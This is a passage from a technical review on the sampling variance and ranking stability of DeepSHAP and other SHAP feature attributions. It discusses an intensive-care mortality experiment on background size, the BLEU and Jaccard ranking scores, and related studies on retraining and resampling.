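| Baseline | No features present | $x_1$ only | $x_2$ only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Variance | 0.6875 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

When $x_2$ joins the empty coalition, the independent-noise formula gives its marginal contribution a variance of 1 + 0.6875 = 1.6875. The actual contributions are 0, 1, 0 and 0, and their variance is 0.1875, one ninth as large. The variance is smaller because the payoffs with and without $x_2$ are both high for the baselines with $x_1=1$ and low for the others, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the variation they share.

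Sharing baselines can also increase the variance of an explanation, because errors in different marginal contributions no longer average out. If each coalition had an independent baseline, the exact Shapley value of either feature would have a variance of 0.484. With one baseline shared by all coalitions, the variance is 0.172 for $x_2$ but 0.797 for $x_1$. Both marginal contributions of $x_1$ are large when the baseline is (0, 1) and zero when it is (1, 0) or (1, 1), so averaging them removes little noise. An analyst who assumed independent noise would overestimate the variance of $x_2$ almost threefold and underestimate that of $x_1$ by about 40%.

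Covert and Lee's formulation describes DeepSHAP's randomness better. They write a random payoff as $V(S,U)$, where a single random quantity $U$ affects every coalition. Once $U$ is fixed, the game is deterministic and has ordinary Shapley values. They developed this for methods that explain a model's behavior over an entire dataset, but it also fits a redrawn background if $U$ stands for the baselines.

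Heese and colleagues suggest further research on noise that is correlated between coalitions and on how random payoffs affect DeepSHAP. For sampling variation, the formula $s_i/\sqrt m$ already accounts for correlation between coalitions, because it uses the spread of complete single-baseline attributions, which includes whatever cancels or accumulates between coalitions. It requires only that the baselines be independent of one another.

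## The intensive-care experiment on background size

The background sample size DeepSHAP needs depends on how much a network's attributions vary between baselines, so researchers have to measure it on trained networks. Han Yuan, Mingxuan Liu and three colleagues did this in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, using a network that predicts which intensive-care patients will die in hospital. They redrew the background 100 times at each of several sizes and measured how much DeepSHAP's explanations changed. They posted a first version in 2022 and published the paper in 2023 in the Tiny Papers track of ICLR, a machine learning conference.

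### The patients, the network and the redraws

The data come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston teaching hospital from 2001 to 2012. Yuan and colleagues used 44,918 admissions. The patient died in hospital in 3,958 of these (8.8%). The 21 features are age, seven vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, and 13 blood tests.

Xie, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) describe a cohort with exactly the same counts in *AutoScore*, so the two research groups probably prepared the data in the same way. The *AutoScore* cohort covers patients aged 18 to 90 and excludes admissions in which the patient died within a day of entering intensive care or more than half of the measurements were missing. Xie and colleagues averaged each patient's vital signs and blood tests over the first day and replaced implausible values with the median. Their 24 features included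 sex, race and type of insurance, which the background experiment dropped.

The network is small, with about 11,000 weights. It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 ReLUs, and a sigmoid output. The researchers trained it on 31,442 admissions, drew the backgrounds from the same records, and kept the other 13,476 admissions for explanation.

The researchers tested background sizes from 100 to 1,000. For each redraw of the background, they ran SHAP's DeepExplainer on all 13,476 cases and recorded every attribution and the feature ranking, which orders features by their absolute attributions summed over all cases. At a background size of 1,000, the 100 redraws alone require about 1.3 billion comparisons between a case and a baseline, which is practical only for a small network.

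The network and the explained cases stayed the same, so any change in the explanations came from the background. Two random backgrounds of 1,000 records drawn from 31,442 have only about 32 records in common on average, so this overlap can explain little of the agreement between runs.

### How much the attributions changed

For each feature and each case, the researchers calculated the variance of the 100 absolute attributions. They then added up these variances over all $N=13{,}476$ cases:

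$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{99}\sum_{k=1}^{100}\Bigl(|\hat\phi_{ik}|-\overline{|\hat\phi_i|}\Bigr)^2.$$

Here $\hat\phi_{ik}$ is the feature's attribution for case $i$ in redraw $k$, and the bar marks the average over the 100 redraws. The table gives the results for eight of the 21 features. The last column and the bottom row are calculated from the published figures and do not appear in the paper.

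| Feature | m = 100 | m = 300 | m = 500 | m = 1,000 | Fall from 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platelets | 325.33 | 75.95 | 49.46 | 23.21 | 14.0-fold |
| Systolic blood pressure | 271.31 | 78.28 | 44.27 | 24.13 | 11.2-fold |
| Age | 153.31 | 34.34 | 22.16 | 11.21 | 13.7-fold |
| Chloride | 67.52 | 11.69 | 7.85 | 3.17 | 21.3-fold |
| Sodium | 60.20 | 9.66 | 6.54 | 2.65 | 22.7-fold |
| Heart rate | 26.71 | 13.38 | 8.85 | 5.20 | 5.1-fold |
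| Anion gap | 5.64 | 2.59 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 7.3-fold |
| Temperature | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 10.0-fold |
| All 21 features | 1,657 | 427 | 256 | 130 | 12.8-fold |

The variance fell for every feature at every step. Since the standard error of an attribution is $s_i/\sqrt m$, ten times as many baselines should reduce the variance tenfold. The actual reductions ranged from 5.1-fold for heart rate to 22.7-fold for sodium, with a median of about 13.

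Some of this spread is chance, because 100 redraws give only a rough estimate of a variance. If the errors are normal and move together across patients, a true tenfold fall in variance would be measured as a fall of between about 7-fold and 15-fold in 95% of experiments. Five features (heart rate, hemoglobin, hematocrit, chloride and sodium) lie outside that range, when only one would be expected to by chance. Four of the five form closely related pairs, since sodium and chloride levels tend to rise and fall together, and hemoglobin and hematocrit both reflect the amount of red blood cells. A few unusual backgrounds could therefore have affected both features in a pair.

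The discrepancy seems to come from the figures for 100 baselines. Between 300 and 1,000 baselines, the total over all features fell 3.30-fold, close to the 3.33-fold fall that theory predicts. The falls for individual features ranged from 2.6-fold to 4.3-fold, a spread that chance could easily produce. Between 100 and 300 baselines, the total fell 3.9-fold instead of the predicted 3-fold. The 100 small backgrounds may have included some unusual ones, in which a few extreme patients had a large influence. Repeating the experiment at that size with new draws would show whether the discrepancy was due to chance.

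### What the variance formula misses

Because the formula uses absolute values, it ignores changes of sign. Suppose a patient's platelet count gets an attribution of 0.02 in half of the redraws and −0.02 in the other half. Every absolute value is 0.02, so the formula gives a variance of zero, even though the platelet count raises the predicted risk of death in half of the explanations and lowers it in the rest. A doctor would care more about that change of sign than about a change from 0.02 to 0.03.

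The absolute values also make the fall in variance between 100 and 1,000 baselines look smaller than it is. Attributions change sign more often when there are fewer baselines, so the formula understates the variance more at 100. If errors are normal, a tenfold fall can look as small as 5.3-fold, which happens when an attribution's true value is about 0.6 standard errors from zero at 100 baselines. Sign changes could therefore explain much of why the fall for heart rate is so small. They can't explain the falls of more than tenfold, because they only make a fall look smaller.

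The sizes of the variances are harder to explain than the ratios. With 100 baselines, the variance for platelets is 325.33. Dividing this by 13,476 cases and taking the square root gives a typical error of about 0.155 per case. According to Yuan and colleagues, the network outputs a probability of death, so the platelet attribution would typically be off by about 15 percentage points, in a group where 8.8% of patients died.

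Exact Shapley values could not vary that much. A probability can't change by more than 1, so an exact single-baseline value lies between −1 and 1, and its standard deviation is at most 1. The standard error with 100 baselines is then at most 0.1, which limits the summed variance to $13{,}476\times0.01\approx135$. Age, systolic pressure, mean arterial pressure, blood urea nitrogen and platelets all exceed this limit. With 1,000 baselines, the limit is 13.5, and three features still exceed it. The variance for platelets is 1.7 times the limit, which is too large to be explained by chance if the errors are normal.

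One possible reason is that the program explained something other than the probability, such as the score that enters the sigmoid, which has no upper limit. The other possible reason is that DeepSHAP's attributions went far outside the range possible for exact Shapley values. This can happen when large effects cancel, as in the earlier ReLU example. If a network computes the sigmoid of $x_1-x_2$ and both features rise from 0 to 20, DeepSHAP gives them 5 and −5, while the exact values are about 0.5 and −0.5.

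If the output was a probability, the table is evidence of a large approximation error, which the experiment was not designed to measure. The researchers have published their code, so someone could check. Until then, it is safer to rely on the ratios of the variances between background sizes than on the variances themselves. The published tables also omit each feature's average attribution, so readers can't tell how large the errors are relative to the attributions.

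### Two scores for comparing rankings

The researchers adapted two measures to compare feature rankings. BLEU scores machine translations by counting the short word sequences they share with a human translation. The Jaccard index divides the number of items that two sets have in common by the number of distinct items across both.

Both scores begin by cutting each ranking into four groups of about equal size, from the most important features to the least important. For BLEU, the researchers list the pairs of neighbors within each group, in order. They then find the share $p_q$ of these pairs that also occurs in the same group of the other ranking, and average the fourth roots:

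$$\mathrm{BLEU}_Q=\frac14\sum_{q=1}^{4}p_q^{1/4}.$$

The Jaccard score does not depend on the order within a group. If $A_q$ and $B_q$ are the sets of features in group $q$ of the two rankings, it is

$$\mathrm{Jaccard}_Q=\frac14\sum_{q=1}^{4}\frac{|A_q\cap B_q|}{|A_q\cup B_q|}.$$

The paper illustrates both scores with two rankings of 12 items. One lists a to l in alphabetical order, and the other swaps b with c and g with h. The first group of three is a, b, c in one ranking and a, c, b in the other. The neighboring pairs are therefore ab and bc in one and ac and cb in the other, so none match and $p_1$ is 0. The third group also has no matching pairs, while the second and fourth match completely. The paper mistakenly gives the BLEU score as 0.25, but the average of 0, 1, 0 and 1 is 0.5. The Jaccard score is 1 because each group contains the same three items in both rankings.

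A more familiar measure is Kendall's tau, which the researchers did not use. It is the share of item pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The twelve items in the example form 66 pairs, and two of those pairs change order, so tau is (64 − 2)/66 = 0.94. The table compares the three measures on this example and two others.

| Change to the ranking of 12 items | BLEU | Jaccard | Kendall's tau |
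|---|---|---|---|
| Swap b with c, and g with h | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Swap c with d | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Reverse the order within every group | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

Swapping c and d changes the ranking less than the paper's two swaps do, but it gives a lower Jaccard score because c and d are on opposite sides of a boundary between groups. BLEU can instead penalize a swap within a group more heavily. A swap inside a small group can remove every matching pair, while a swap across a boundary removes only one pair from each of the two groups. Unlike Kendall's tau, both scores therefore depend on where the boundaries fall.

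The fourth root also makes the BLEU scores hard to interpret. With 21 features, each group has five or six members and so four or five neighboring pairs. A group with four pairs scores 0.71 if just one matches and 0 if none do. A group's average score therefore mostly measures how often two rankings share any neighboring pair.

### How much the rankings changed

The 100 redraws at each size give 100 rankings, which form 4,950 pairs. The researchers averaged the two scores over all these pairs. (Their printed formulas omit the division by 4,950.) Agreement improved as the background grew, although even at 1,000 baselines it was far from perfect:

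| BLEU score | m = 100 | m = 200 | m = 300 | m = 400 | m = 500 | m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 0.478 | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.605 | 0.594 | 0.657 |
| Second quarter | 0.269 | 0.313 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.387 | 0.476 |
| Third quarter | 0.360 | 0.380 | 0.446 | 0.488 | 0.509 | 0.624 |
| Bottom quarter | 0.619 | 0.643 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 0.739 | 0.818 |
| Average | 0.432 | 0.464 | 0.510 | 0.545 | 0.557 | 0.644 |

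The first version of the paper repeated these BLEU figures in the table meant for the Jaccard scores. The 2023 revision corrects the table. The average Jaccard score was 0.868 with 100 baselines and 0.924 with 1,000.

The same rankings look different under the two scores. When two groups of five differ by one member, their Jaccard score is 0.67 instead of 1. The average would be 0.868 if about 40% of the groups differed by one member and the rest were identical. With 1,000 baselines, that share is about 23%. Two random rankings of 21 features would score about 0.15. So even a background of 100 is usually enough to find roughly which features belong near the top and near the bottom.

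The order within the groups is much less certain. In the second quarter, the average BLEU score with 100 baselines was 0.269. Since a single match gives a group of five or six a score of at least 0.67, at least about 60% of the comparisons had no matching pair of neighbors in that quarter. With 1,000 baselines, more than 25% still had none.

The rankings also stabilized more slowly than the attributions. When the number of baselines increased from 100 to 1,000, the typical error of an attribution, estimated from the total variance, fell by about 72%, while the Jaccard score's distance from 1 fell by only 42%. Features of nearly equal importance can keep swapping ranks even when their attributions hardly change.

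Yuan and colleagues conclude that SHAP is "trustworthy" for evaluating feature importance but that users should be careful with the exact order. The caution about order is well supported. The experiment doesn't show that the importance values are trustworthy, because it only compares DeepSHAP with itself. Neither score measures how often the top feature changed, although the top feature is often the result that readers remember.

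### Are the middle ranks really the least stable?

The BLEU scores were higher in the top and bottom quarters than in the two middle ones, and the researchers describe the same U-shape for the Jaccard scores. They infer that SHAP ranks the most and least important features more reliably than those in between. However, the pattern is lopsided, because the bottom quarter was the most stable at every background size, and with 1,000 baselines the top quarter scored only slightly higher than the third (0.657 against 0.624).

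A U-shape could appear even if all ranks were equally stable. Features can cross two boundaries to leave a middle group, but only one to leave the top or bottom group. If every pair of neighbors in the ranking is equally likely to swap, the middle groups exchange members twice as often as the end groups and so get lower Jaccard scores.

This effect is probably weaker for BLEU, because a swap across a boundary removes only one neighboring pair from a group. It may be too weak to explain the difference between 0.478 and 0.269. To separate the two explanations, one could report how often each pair of neighbors in the average ranking changes order, without dividing the ranking into groups.

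The stability of a feature's rank depends on the gap to its neighbors relative to the sampling error, not directly on its position. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, built a statistical test on this comparison. For each of the top features, the test checks whether its lead over every lower-ranked feature is too large to come from sampling error alone. The test assumes that the errors of different features are independent, which is not true of DeepSHAP because all features share the same baselines. But it addresses the question behind the U-shape directly, because it tests individual ranks instead of averaging over quarters.

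In the hospital data, small variances may explain why the bottom of the ranking was so stable. With 100 baselines, the summed variance was 0.50 for temperature, 1.56 for hemoglobin and 1.70 for blood oxygen, compared with more than 150 for each of the five most variable features. If the features with the smallest variances also have the smallest attributions, as seems likely, their attributions would rarely change enough to move them out of the bottom group.

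A dataset with many unimportant features could behave differently. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) retrained models that use 47 features to predict whether a shipment will travel by air. In their tree ensembles, the features with attributions close to zero changed order from one training run to the next, while the top five stayed fairly constant, with a Jaccard index of about 0.8. The index for the top five was 0.38 in one of the neural networks.

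Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, found a pattern closer to the one in the hospital data. They trained 100 tree ensembles to predict credit card defaults, changing only the random seed. The most important feature kept its rank, and features in the middle moved more. Both studies varied the model instead of the background, so they are only indirect evidence about DeepSHAP. Together they suggest that the top ranks are commonly stable, but whether the bottom ranks are stable depends on the dataset.

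### One hospital, one network and no exact values

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one dataset and one network, with a limited number of redraws (100 per background size). The variance should fall at the same rate in other networks, because that rate follows from averaging independent draws. The BLEU and Jaccard scores will probably differ, because they depend on how many features there are and how close they are in importance.

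Hwang and colleagues varied the background size on other data and found a similar improvement, though they used KernelSHAP. Their credit network had only ten features, and the redrawn background should explain nearly all of the variation between its runs. With 100 baselines, two runs on the same borrower disagreed about which three features ranked highest in 49% of comparisons, and this fell to 19% with 1,600 baselines. On a small diabetes dataset, the disagreement almost disappeared when the background was the whole training set of 313 records. In some of their tests, however, disagreement did not fall with every increase in background size.

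The hospital experiment also compares rankings only with others of the same background size, not with the ranking from all 31,442 training records. It can therefore miss an error that the rankings share. Small backgrounds inflate the importance of weak features by a similar amount in every redraw. If this lifts a weak feature above a stronger one each time, the rankings agree and score highly even though the order is wrong. A single run on the full training set would have provided a reference free of sampling variation, with about a third of the computation of the 100 redraws at a size of 1,000.

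Even that reference would contain DeepSHAP's approximation error, because the experiment includes no exact Shapley values. Computing them would have taken about 210 million evaluations per patient, but the network is small enough that a graphics card could have handled a sample of patients. The exact algorithm of Boetius and colleagues might now require less computation. Comparing DeepSHAP with exact values would also show whether the very large variances for platelets and blood pressure come from its local rules or from the choice of output.

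## Other experiments on brain scans, repeated runs and retrained models

Yuan and colleagues kept one neural network trained on hospital data fixed and changed only the background data. Other researchers have measured how SHAP explanations vary on images, credit records and gene data. Most used a different explainer or retrained the model between runs, so their results only partly apply to DeepSHAP.

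### Brain images and brain recordings

Li and colleagues (2020), working in medical imaging, made an early attempt to estimate the uncertainty of SHAP feature importance. *Efficient Shapley Explanation for Features Importance Estimation Under Uncertainty* tests their method on handwritten digits and brain images. Ecosyste.ms' *DistDeepSHAP* entry describes the accompanying code as improving DeepSHAP "by uncertainty quantification". Repeating the experiments would mean rebuilding an old software environment, because the code requires Captum 0.3.1 and PyTorch 1.7.1, which date from around the end of 2020. Heese and colleagues, who derived formulas for random payoffs, describe this earlier work as taking a "purely empirical perspective on sampling uncertainty".

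Studies of brain data still use small backgrounds. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) applies Captum's DeepSHAP to networks that detect depression from EEG recordings of electrical activity at the scalp. The researchers used cross-validation, which trains a new network on a different part of the data in each round, or fold, and drew 40 random training samples as the background for each fold. They explained 4,000 test samples across all folds, averaged the absolute attributions over time, people and folds, and ranked the electrodes by the result. They warn that small backgrounds may give unstable estimates, but using all the training data would have taken far more computation.

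By the $s_i/\sqrt m$ rule, the standard error with 40 baselines is 1.6 times as large as with 100 and five times as large as with 1,000. Averaging over folds reduces this error, because each fold has its own background. But the researchers took absolute values before averaging, so weak signals still look stronger than they are. Disagreement between folds would also be hard to interpret, because the network, its training data and the background all change at once.

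### Five explanations of the same person

Hwang and colleagues separated these sources on four tables of personal data. They trained decision trees, random forests, boosted trees, ordinary neural networks and FT-Transformers, which are transformers adapted to tables. They then kept each model fixed, explained its prediction for every person in the test set five times with different random seeds, and compared all ten pairs of explanations.

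They used KernelSHAP and PermutationSHAP instead of DeepSHAP because they wanted the same explainers for trees and networks. PermutationSHAP averages each feature's contribution over sampled orders of the features. The table gives KernelSHAP's results for the FT-Transformer with 100 random baselines. The task in ACS Income is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and Give Me Some Credit is the borrower data from the earlier comparison of leading features.

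| Dataset | Features | Training records | People explained | Pairs of runs with different top-three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 790 | 198 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 313 | 79 | 30% |
| ACS Income | 8 | 36,768 | 9,192 | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 36,000 | 9,000 | 49% |

On the last three datasets, KernelSHAP could evaluate every coalition, so the redrawn background should explain nearly all of the disagreement. These three results are the most relevant to DeepSHAP because they show how much exact Shapley values change when the background does, and DeepSHAP averages over baselines in the same way. The percentages would still differ for DeepSHAP, because its single-baseline attributions have a different spread and its approximation error can change the gaps between features.

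The Diabetes figure is low for a background of 100 because the training set has only 313 records. Two random backgrounds share about 32 records on average, and drawing without replacement lowers the standard error by about 17%. If the training set had been much larger, with the same spread of attributions, the top three would have changed more often.

A change in the top three features can be minor, such as the third and fourth swapping places. The leading feature was the same in all five runs for 92% of people in German Credit and 89% in Diabetes, but for only 32% of borrowers in Give Me Some Credit.

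The researchers also ran KernelSHAP on a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, sampling 1,024 of the $2^{278}$ coalitions and then giving only ten features a nonzero attribution. The top three features differed in 78% to 84% of comparisons, depending on the network and the method of choosing the background. Little of this result carries over to DeepSHAP, because it doesn't sample coalitions or select a fixed number of features.

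### What counts as a large disagreement?

To judge whether two explanations differ by a lot, Hwang and colleagues compared their results with random references. Their first measure was the ordinary Euclidean distance between two lists of attributions. For a reference, they divided a fixed total $T$ of attribution at random among $d$ features, with an average share $\rho$ going to the top $r$ features. Two such random divisions $X$ and $Y$ have an expected squared distance of

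$$E\|X-Y\|^2=\frac{2T^2}{\kappa+1}\Bigl(1-\sum_{i=1}^{d}p_i^2\Bigr),$$

where $p_i$ is the average share of feature $i$: $\rho/r$ for each top feature and $(1-\rho)/(d-r)$ for each of the others. A larger $\kappa$ makes the divisions more alike. They set $T$ to 0.4, the average over their datasets, and tried several values of $\rho$ and $\kappa$. For the ten features of Give Me Some Credit, the smallest reference distance is 0.125.

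With 100 baselines, the share of pairs that exceeded the reference distance rounded to 0% for every model and dataset. This is weak evidence of stability because the threshold is so high. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations from random backgrounds were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from an explanation that used the full training set. Distances this small were enough to change the top three in half of the comparisons.

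For rankings, the researchers used the Jaccard distance between the top-three sets, which is 1 minus the Jaccard index. It is 0 if the sets match and 0.5, 0.8 or 1 if they differ by one, two or three members. They also used rank-biased overlap, which compares the whole ranking but gives more weight to the top. The random reference for both measures is the Mallows model, which produces two noisy copies of a common ranking. For each pair of features that a copy puts in the opposite order, the model multiplies that copy's probability by a number $q$ below 1. With $q=0.3$, a copy has a $0.3/1.3$, or 23%, chance of reversing any given pair of neighbors in the common ranking.

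On German Credit, the lowest average Jaccard distance under this model is 0.298. Since the smallest possible distance between different sets is 0.5, every change in the top three counts as exceeding the reference. But the reference rankings change their top three often as well. With $q=0.3$ and many features, one copy keeps the common top three with a probability of

$$(1-q)(1-q^2)(1-q^3)\approx0.62.$$

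The probability that both copies have the same top three, whether the common one or another, is 43%. The other 57% of pairs "exceed" the reference, a larger share than in any row of the table. The researchers also chose values of $q$ around 0.4 because these matched the variation they had observed. So the percentages do not show that SHAP explanations disagree more than the random model does, and they are better read as simple frequencies. A 49% chance that a second run changes the top three is a practical problem regardless of the reference.

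### Confident predictions

Hwang and colleagues compared explanations for people whose predicted probability was between 0.4 and 0.6, near the decision boundary, with explanations for people whose probability was at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. Explanations were generally less consistent for the uncertain group, as expected. But the rankings for confident predictions also varied, in some cases as much as the random reference. On Give Me Some Credit, several kinds of model gave less consistent explanations for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

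Efficiency helps explain this. Only 6.7% of the borrowers in that dataset fall seriously behind on payments. If the average predicted risk is 7% and a borrower's is 3%, the prediction is confident, but by efficiency the attributions add up to only −4 percentage points. With ten features, these attributions can be so close together that a small sampling error reorders them, as the researchers also suggest. The same reasoning applies to DeepSHAP, because its attributions also satisfy efficiency and its standard error does not depend directly on the model's confidence.

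Explanations varied widely for one German Credit applicant, whom the FT-Transformer gave a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. Across five explanations, six different features appeared in the top three, and none appeared more than three times. The applicant's number of existing credits ranked second in one run and eleventh in another. A lender using two of these explanations could have given the applicant entirely different main reasons for the same refusal.

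This was an extreme case. For the median applicant in the dataset, three features appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs. KernelSHAP also sampled only 1,024 of the 65,536 coalitions for each German Credit applicant, so some of the disagreement would not occur with DeepSHAP.

### The same data, a different network

Retraining adds another source of variation, but whether that variation counts as an error depends on what the explanation is for. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes auditing a model from using it to learn about the world. A rejected applicant wants to know why the lender's actual network refused the loan, so other networks' decisions are irrelevant. A scientist looking for brain regions linked to depression wants to learn about the brain, so an explanation from one network is weak evidence if an equally accurate network points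 to other regions.

In *Partial order*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) studied how much explanations depend on the randomness of training. For each of two regression datasets, they trained about 1,000 networks, changing only the initial weights and the order of the training examples. They kept the networks that predicted better than a random forest and explained their predictions with sampled Shapley values and with integrated gradients. They used confidence intervals to account for the explainers' own sampling error.

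They ranked one feature above another only if every network produced that order and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Some comparisons passed this test even with about 1,000 networks, but a large part of the ranking based on the networks' average attributions lacked this unanimous support. The test is strict because a single network with a different order rules out a comparison, so adding networks can only rule out more. An order found in 999 of 1,000 networks would count as unsupported, although few people would call it unreliable.

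Laberge and colleagues suggest that hybrid inputs may be why networks with similar accuracy give different explanations, since training does not force the networks to agree on these inputs. DeepSHAP may be less exposed to this problem because it never runs the network on hybrid inputs.

However, DeepSHAP's attributions can also differ between networks that compute the same function. In Sundararajan and colleagues' example, $x_1$ gets 1.5 in one network and 2 in the other. If training produced each network half the time, the attribution of $x_1$ would have a standard deviation of 0.25 between runs, although the predictions and the exact Shapley values would not change. Experiments with exact or sampled Shapley values can't detect this part of the variation, so they may understate the effect of retraining on DeepSHAP.

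### Intervals for the best network's explanation

Marx and colleagues did use DeepSHAP, on networks that recognize handwritten digits. They wanted to estimate the explanation of the best possible network, the one that would result from unlimited data, using a network trained on a limited number of examples. Nobody can observe the best network, so they simulated cases in which the right answer was available:

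1. Draw a network with random weights from a prior, a distribution that describes which networks are plausible before seeing the data.
2. Use this network to generate new labels for the real inputs.
3. Train a second network on those labels.
4. Explain both networks and record the distance between the explanations.

Repeating this many times shows how far a trained network's explanation tends to be from that of the network that generated the data. For 95% confidence and 100 repetitions, the method uses the 96th smallest distance as its threshold. The interval contains every explanation within that distance of the explanation of the network trained on the real data. On average over networks drawn from the prior, at least 95% of such intervals contain the generating network's explanation. The method adapts conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set the width of an interval.

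The researchers trained convolutional networks on 10, 100 and 1,000 digits and explained the same image of a 2 each time. They calculated the highest and lowest plausible DeepSHAP attributions for every pixel. The gap between them shrank quickly with more training data and was negligible with 10,000 digits. A pixel map from a network trained on ten digits is therefore weak evidence of what distinguishes a 2 in general, because it depends much more on the particular training set than a map from a network trained on 10,000.

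But these intervals don't measure DeepSHAP's approximation error. The method applies DeepSHAP to both networks in each simulation, so an error that affects both explanations equally doesn't increase the distance between them. A narrow interval means DeepSHAP would give similar attributions for the best network, but both sets of attributions could still be far from the exact Shapley values. The intervals also aren't designed to measure the effect of redrawing the background, because the paper defines its Shapley explanations with the dataset as the background.

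The guarantee also depends on the prior, and nobody knows the right distribution for the weights of a convolutional network. Marx and colleagues tried normal distributions centered either at zero or at the weights of a partly trained network. Random weights may produce labels that are much easier or harder to learn than real digits, which would make the simulated distances a poor guide. The researchers tested a wrong prior only on artificial data with linear models. In those tests, the conformal intervals still contained the right explanation in at least 98% of cases, while the rate for a fully Bayesian version fell from 95% to 75% when the prior had the wrong mean.

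A simpler approach, refitting the model many times and reporting the spread of its explanations, performed poorly on the same artificial data. The data had three features, two of them with a correlation of 0.99. Intervals from 100 refits had an average width of 0.25 and contained the right explanation only 51% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Conformal intervals were about four times as wide and contained it 96% of the time. The refits used ridge regression, which tends to spread weight evenly over correlated features, so they could all be wrong in the same direction. Agreement between retrained models, like agreement between redrawn backgrounds, therefore does not prove that the explanations are accurate.

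The researchers trained small networks on eight real tabular regression datasets and calculated intervals for each feature's average absolute Shapley value. The intervals were much more informative for some datasets than for others. Engine displacement, horsepower and weight were clearly important in a dataset on cars' fuel economy, but in a protein dataset the intervals were too wide to support any useful comparison between features.

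### Resampling the data and refitting

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, treat variation from the data as something a feature ranking should take into account. Their method uses the bootstrap, which creates a new dataset by drawing records from the original at random, with replacement. They refit the model on each new dataset, explain the records that the draw left out, and add up each feature's absolute attributions. After many rounds, feature $j$ gets the score

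$$\mathrm{RoSHAP}_j=(1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}.$$

Here $P_{0j}$ is the share of rounds in which the feature's total is zero, $m_j$ is the median of its nonzero totals, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of its totals. (These $m_j$ and $s_j$ are separate from the background size and the spread between baselines.) The score is higher when a feature's totals are larger and more consistent. For example, if two features never have a total of zero, one with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 scores 20, and ranks below one with a median of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, which scores 36.

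In a simulation with 600 records and 1,000 features, only ten features carried information about the outcome. A single run of SHAP on boosted trees placed four of the ten among its top 12 and gave the most informative one an importance of zero. RoSHAP placed eight among its top 12 with both 1,000 bootstrap rounds and ten. Two of the weaker informative features remained hard to find, and one ranked 317th with ten rounds.

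Gene data also have far more features than records. Xiang and colleagues used a leukemia dataset of 72 patients and 7,129 gene measurements. They split the patients into training and test sets in three ways and trained boosted trees each time. All three models classified their test patients perfectly, but the three most important genes differed from model to model. With so many genes and so few patients, many small sets of genes can separate the two types of leukemia. A laboratory that tested only the top genes from one model could miss others that predict equally well.

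The researchers also retrained a vision transformer, an image classifier, 50 times on bootstrap samples of the training images. For one picture of a ship, the largest attribution was on the water in one round and on the ship in another. They interpret this as sensitivity to training randomness, but the changes in the training images could also have caused it. Their experiments on tabular data are clearer because the models they describe used a fixed random seed, which leaves the data as the main source of variation.

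RoSHAP can work with any explainer that divides a prediction among features, including DeepSHAP, but its main experiments on tabular data used tree explainers. Tree models can ignore a feature, which gives it an attribution of exactly zero. A neural network gives nearly every feature some weight, so $P_{0j}$ would usually be zero for DeepSHAP and the score would depend on size and consistency alone. Bootstrap variation also differs from the variation caused by retraining on the full data, because each bootstrap dataset contains only about 63% of the original records. This can matter a great deal when there are 72 patients.

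### How the sources compare in size

A combined formula shows how retraining and redrawing the background add up. Let $w$ stand for a trained network and $\phi_i(w)$ for the attribution DeepSHAP would give feature $i$ if it averaged over all possible baselines. If each run trains a new network and independently draws $m$ baselines, the variance of the attribution is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)=\mathrm{Var}_w\bigl[\phi_i(w)\bigr]+\frac{E_w\bigl[s_i^2(w)\bigr]}{m}.$$

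The first term is the variance from retraining, and the second is the average sampling variance. Only the second falls as the background grows. If the two are equal at 100 baselines, increasing the background to 1,000 reduces the overall standard deviation by 26%, and an unlimited background would reduce it by only 29%. Someone who wants to learn about the world would gain more from explaining several networks than from enlarging the background.

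Hwang and colleagues directly compared the two sources of disagreement, although for KernelSHAP. They first changed the training seed and kept the explainer's seed fixed, then did the reverse. On German Credit and Diabetes, which have fewer than 1,000 training records each, retraining generally caused more disagreement, though not for some models. The explainer caused more on ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit, which have at least 36,000 each.

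This pattern is plausible for DeepSHAP too. More training data should make retrained networks more alike, as the shrinking intervals on the digit networks suggest, while the sampling variance depends on the number of baselines. Which source of variance is larger can therefore change even on the same dataset. The comparison used 100 baselines, and using 1,600 would cut the sampling variance to about a sixteenth without affecting the variance from retraining.

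Retraining the network would change the explanations even on Diabetes, where using all the training records as the background removed almost all disagreement between explanations of the same network.

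## Reducing the variation and reporting what remains

The simplest way to reduce sampling variation is to use more baselines. The standard error is $s_i/\sqrt m$, so using four times as many baselines halves it but makes the computation take four times as long. The approximation error stays about the same.

### How large a background to use

SHAP's documentation for DeepExplainer recommends "something like 100 or 1000 random background samples" and describes using the whole training set as "unreasonably expensive". *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* recommends as many samples as the user's computing resources allow, even the whole training set. The right choice depends on how many inputs need explaining. In the hospital experiment, explaining one patient against all 31,442 training records would take 31,442 comparisons, while explaining all 13,476 test patients against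 1,000 records would take 13.5 million.

Yuan and colleagues suggest a pilot run with 100 baselines to find out what is affordable. If the pilot takes time $C_{100}$, a background of $m$ baselines takes about

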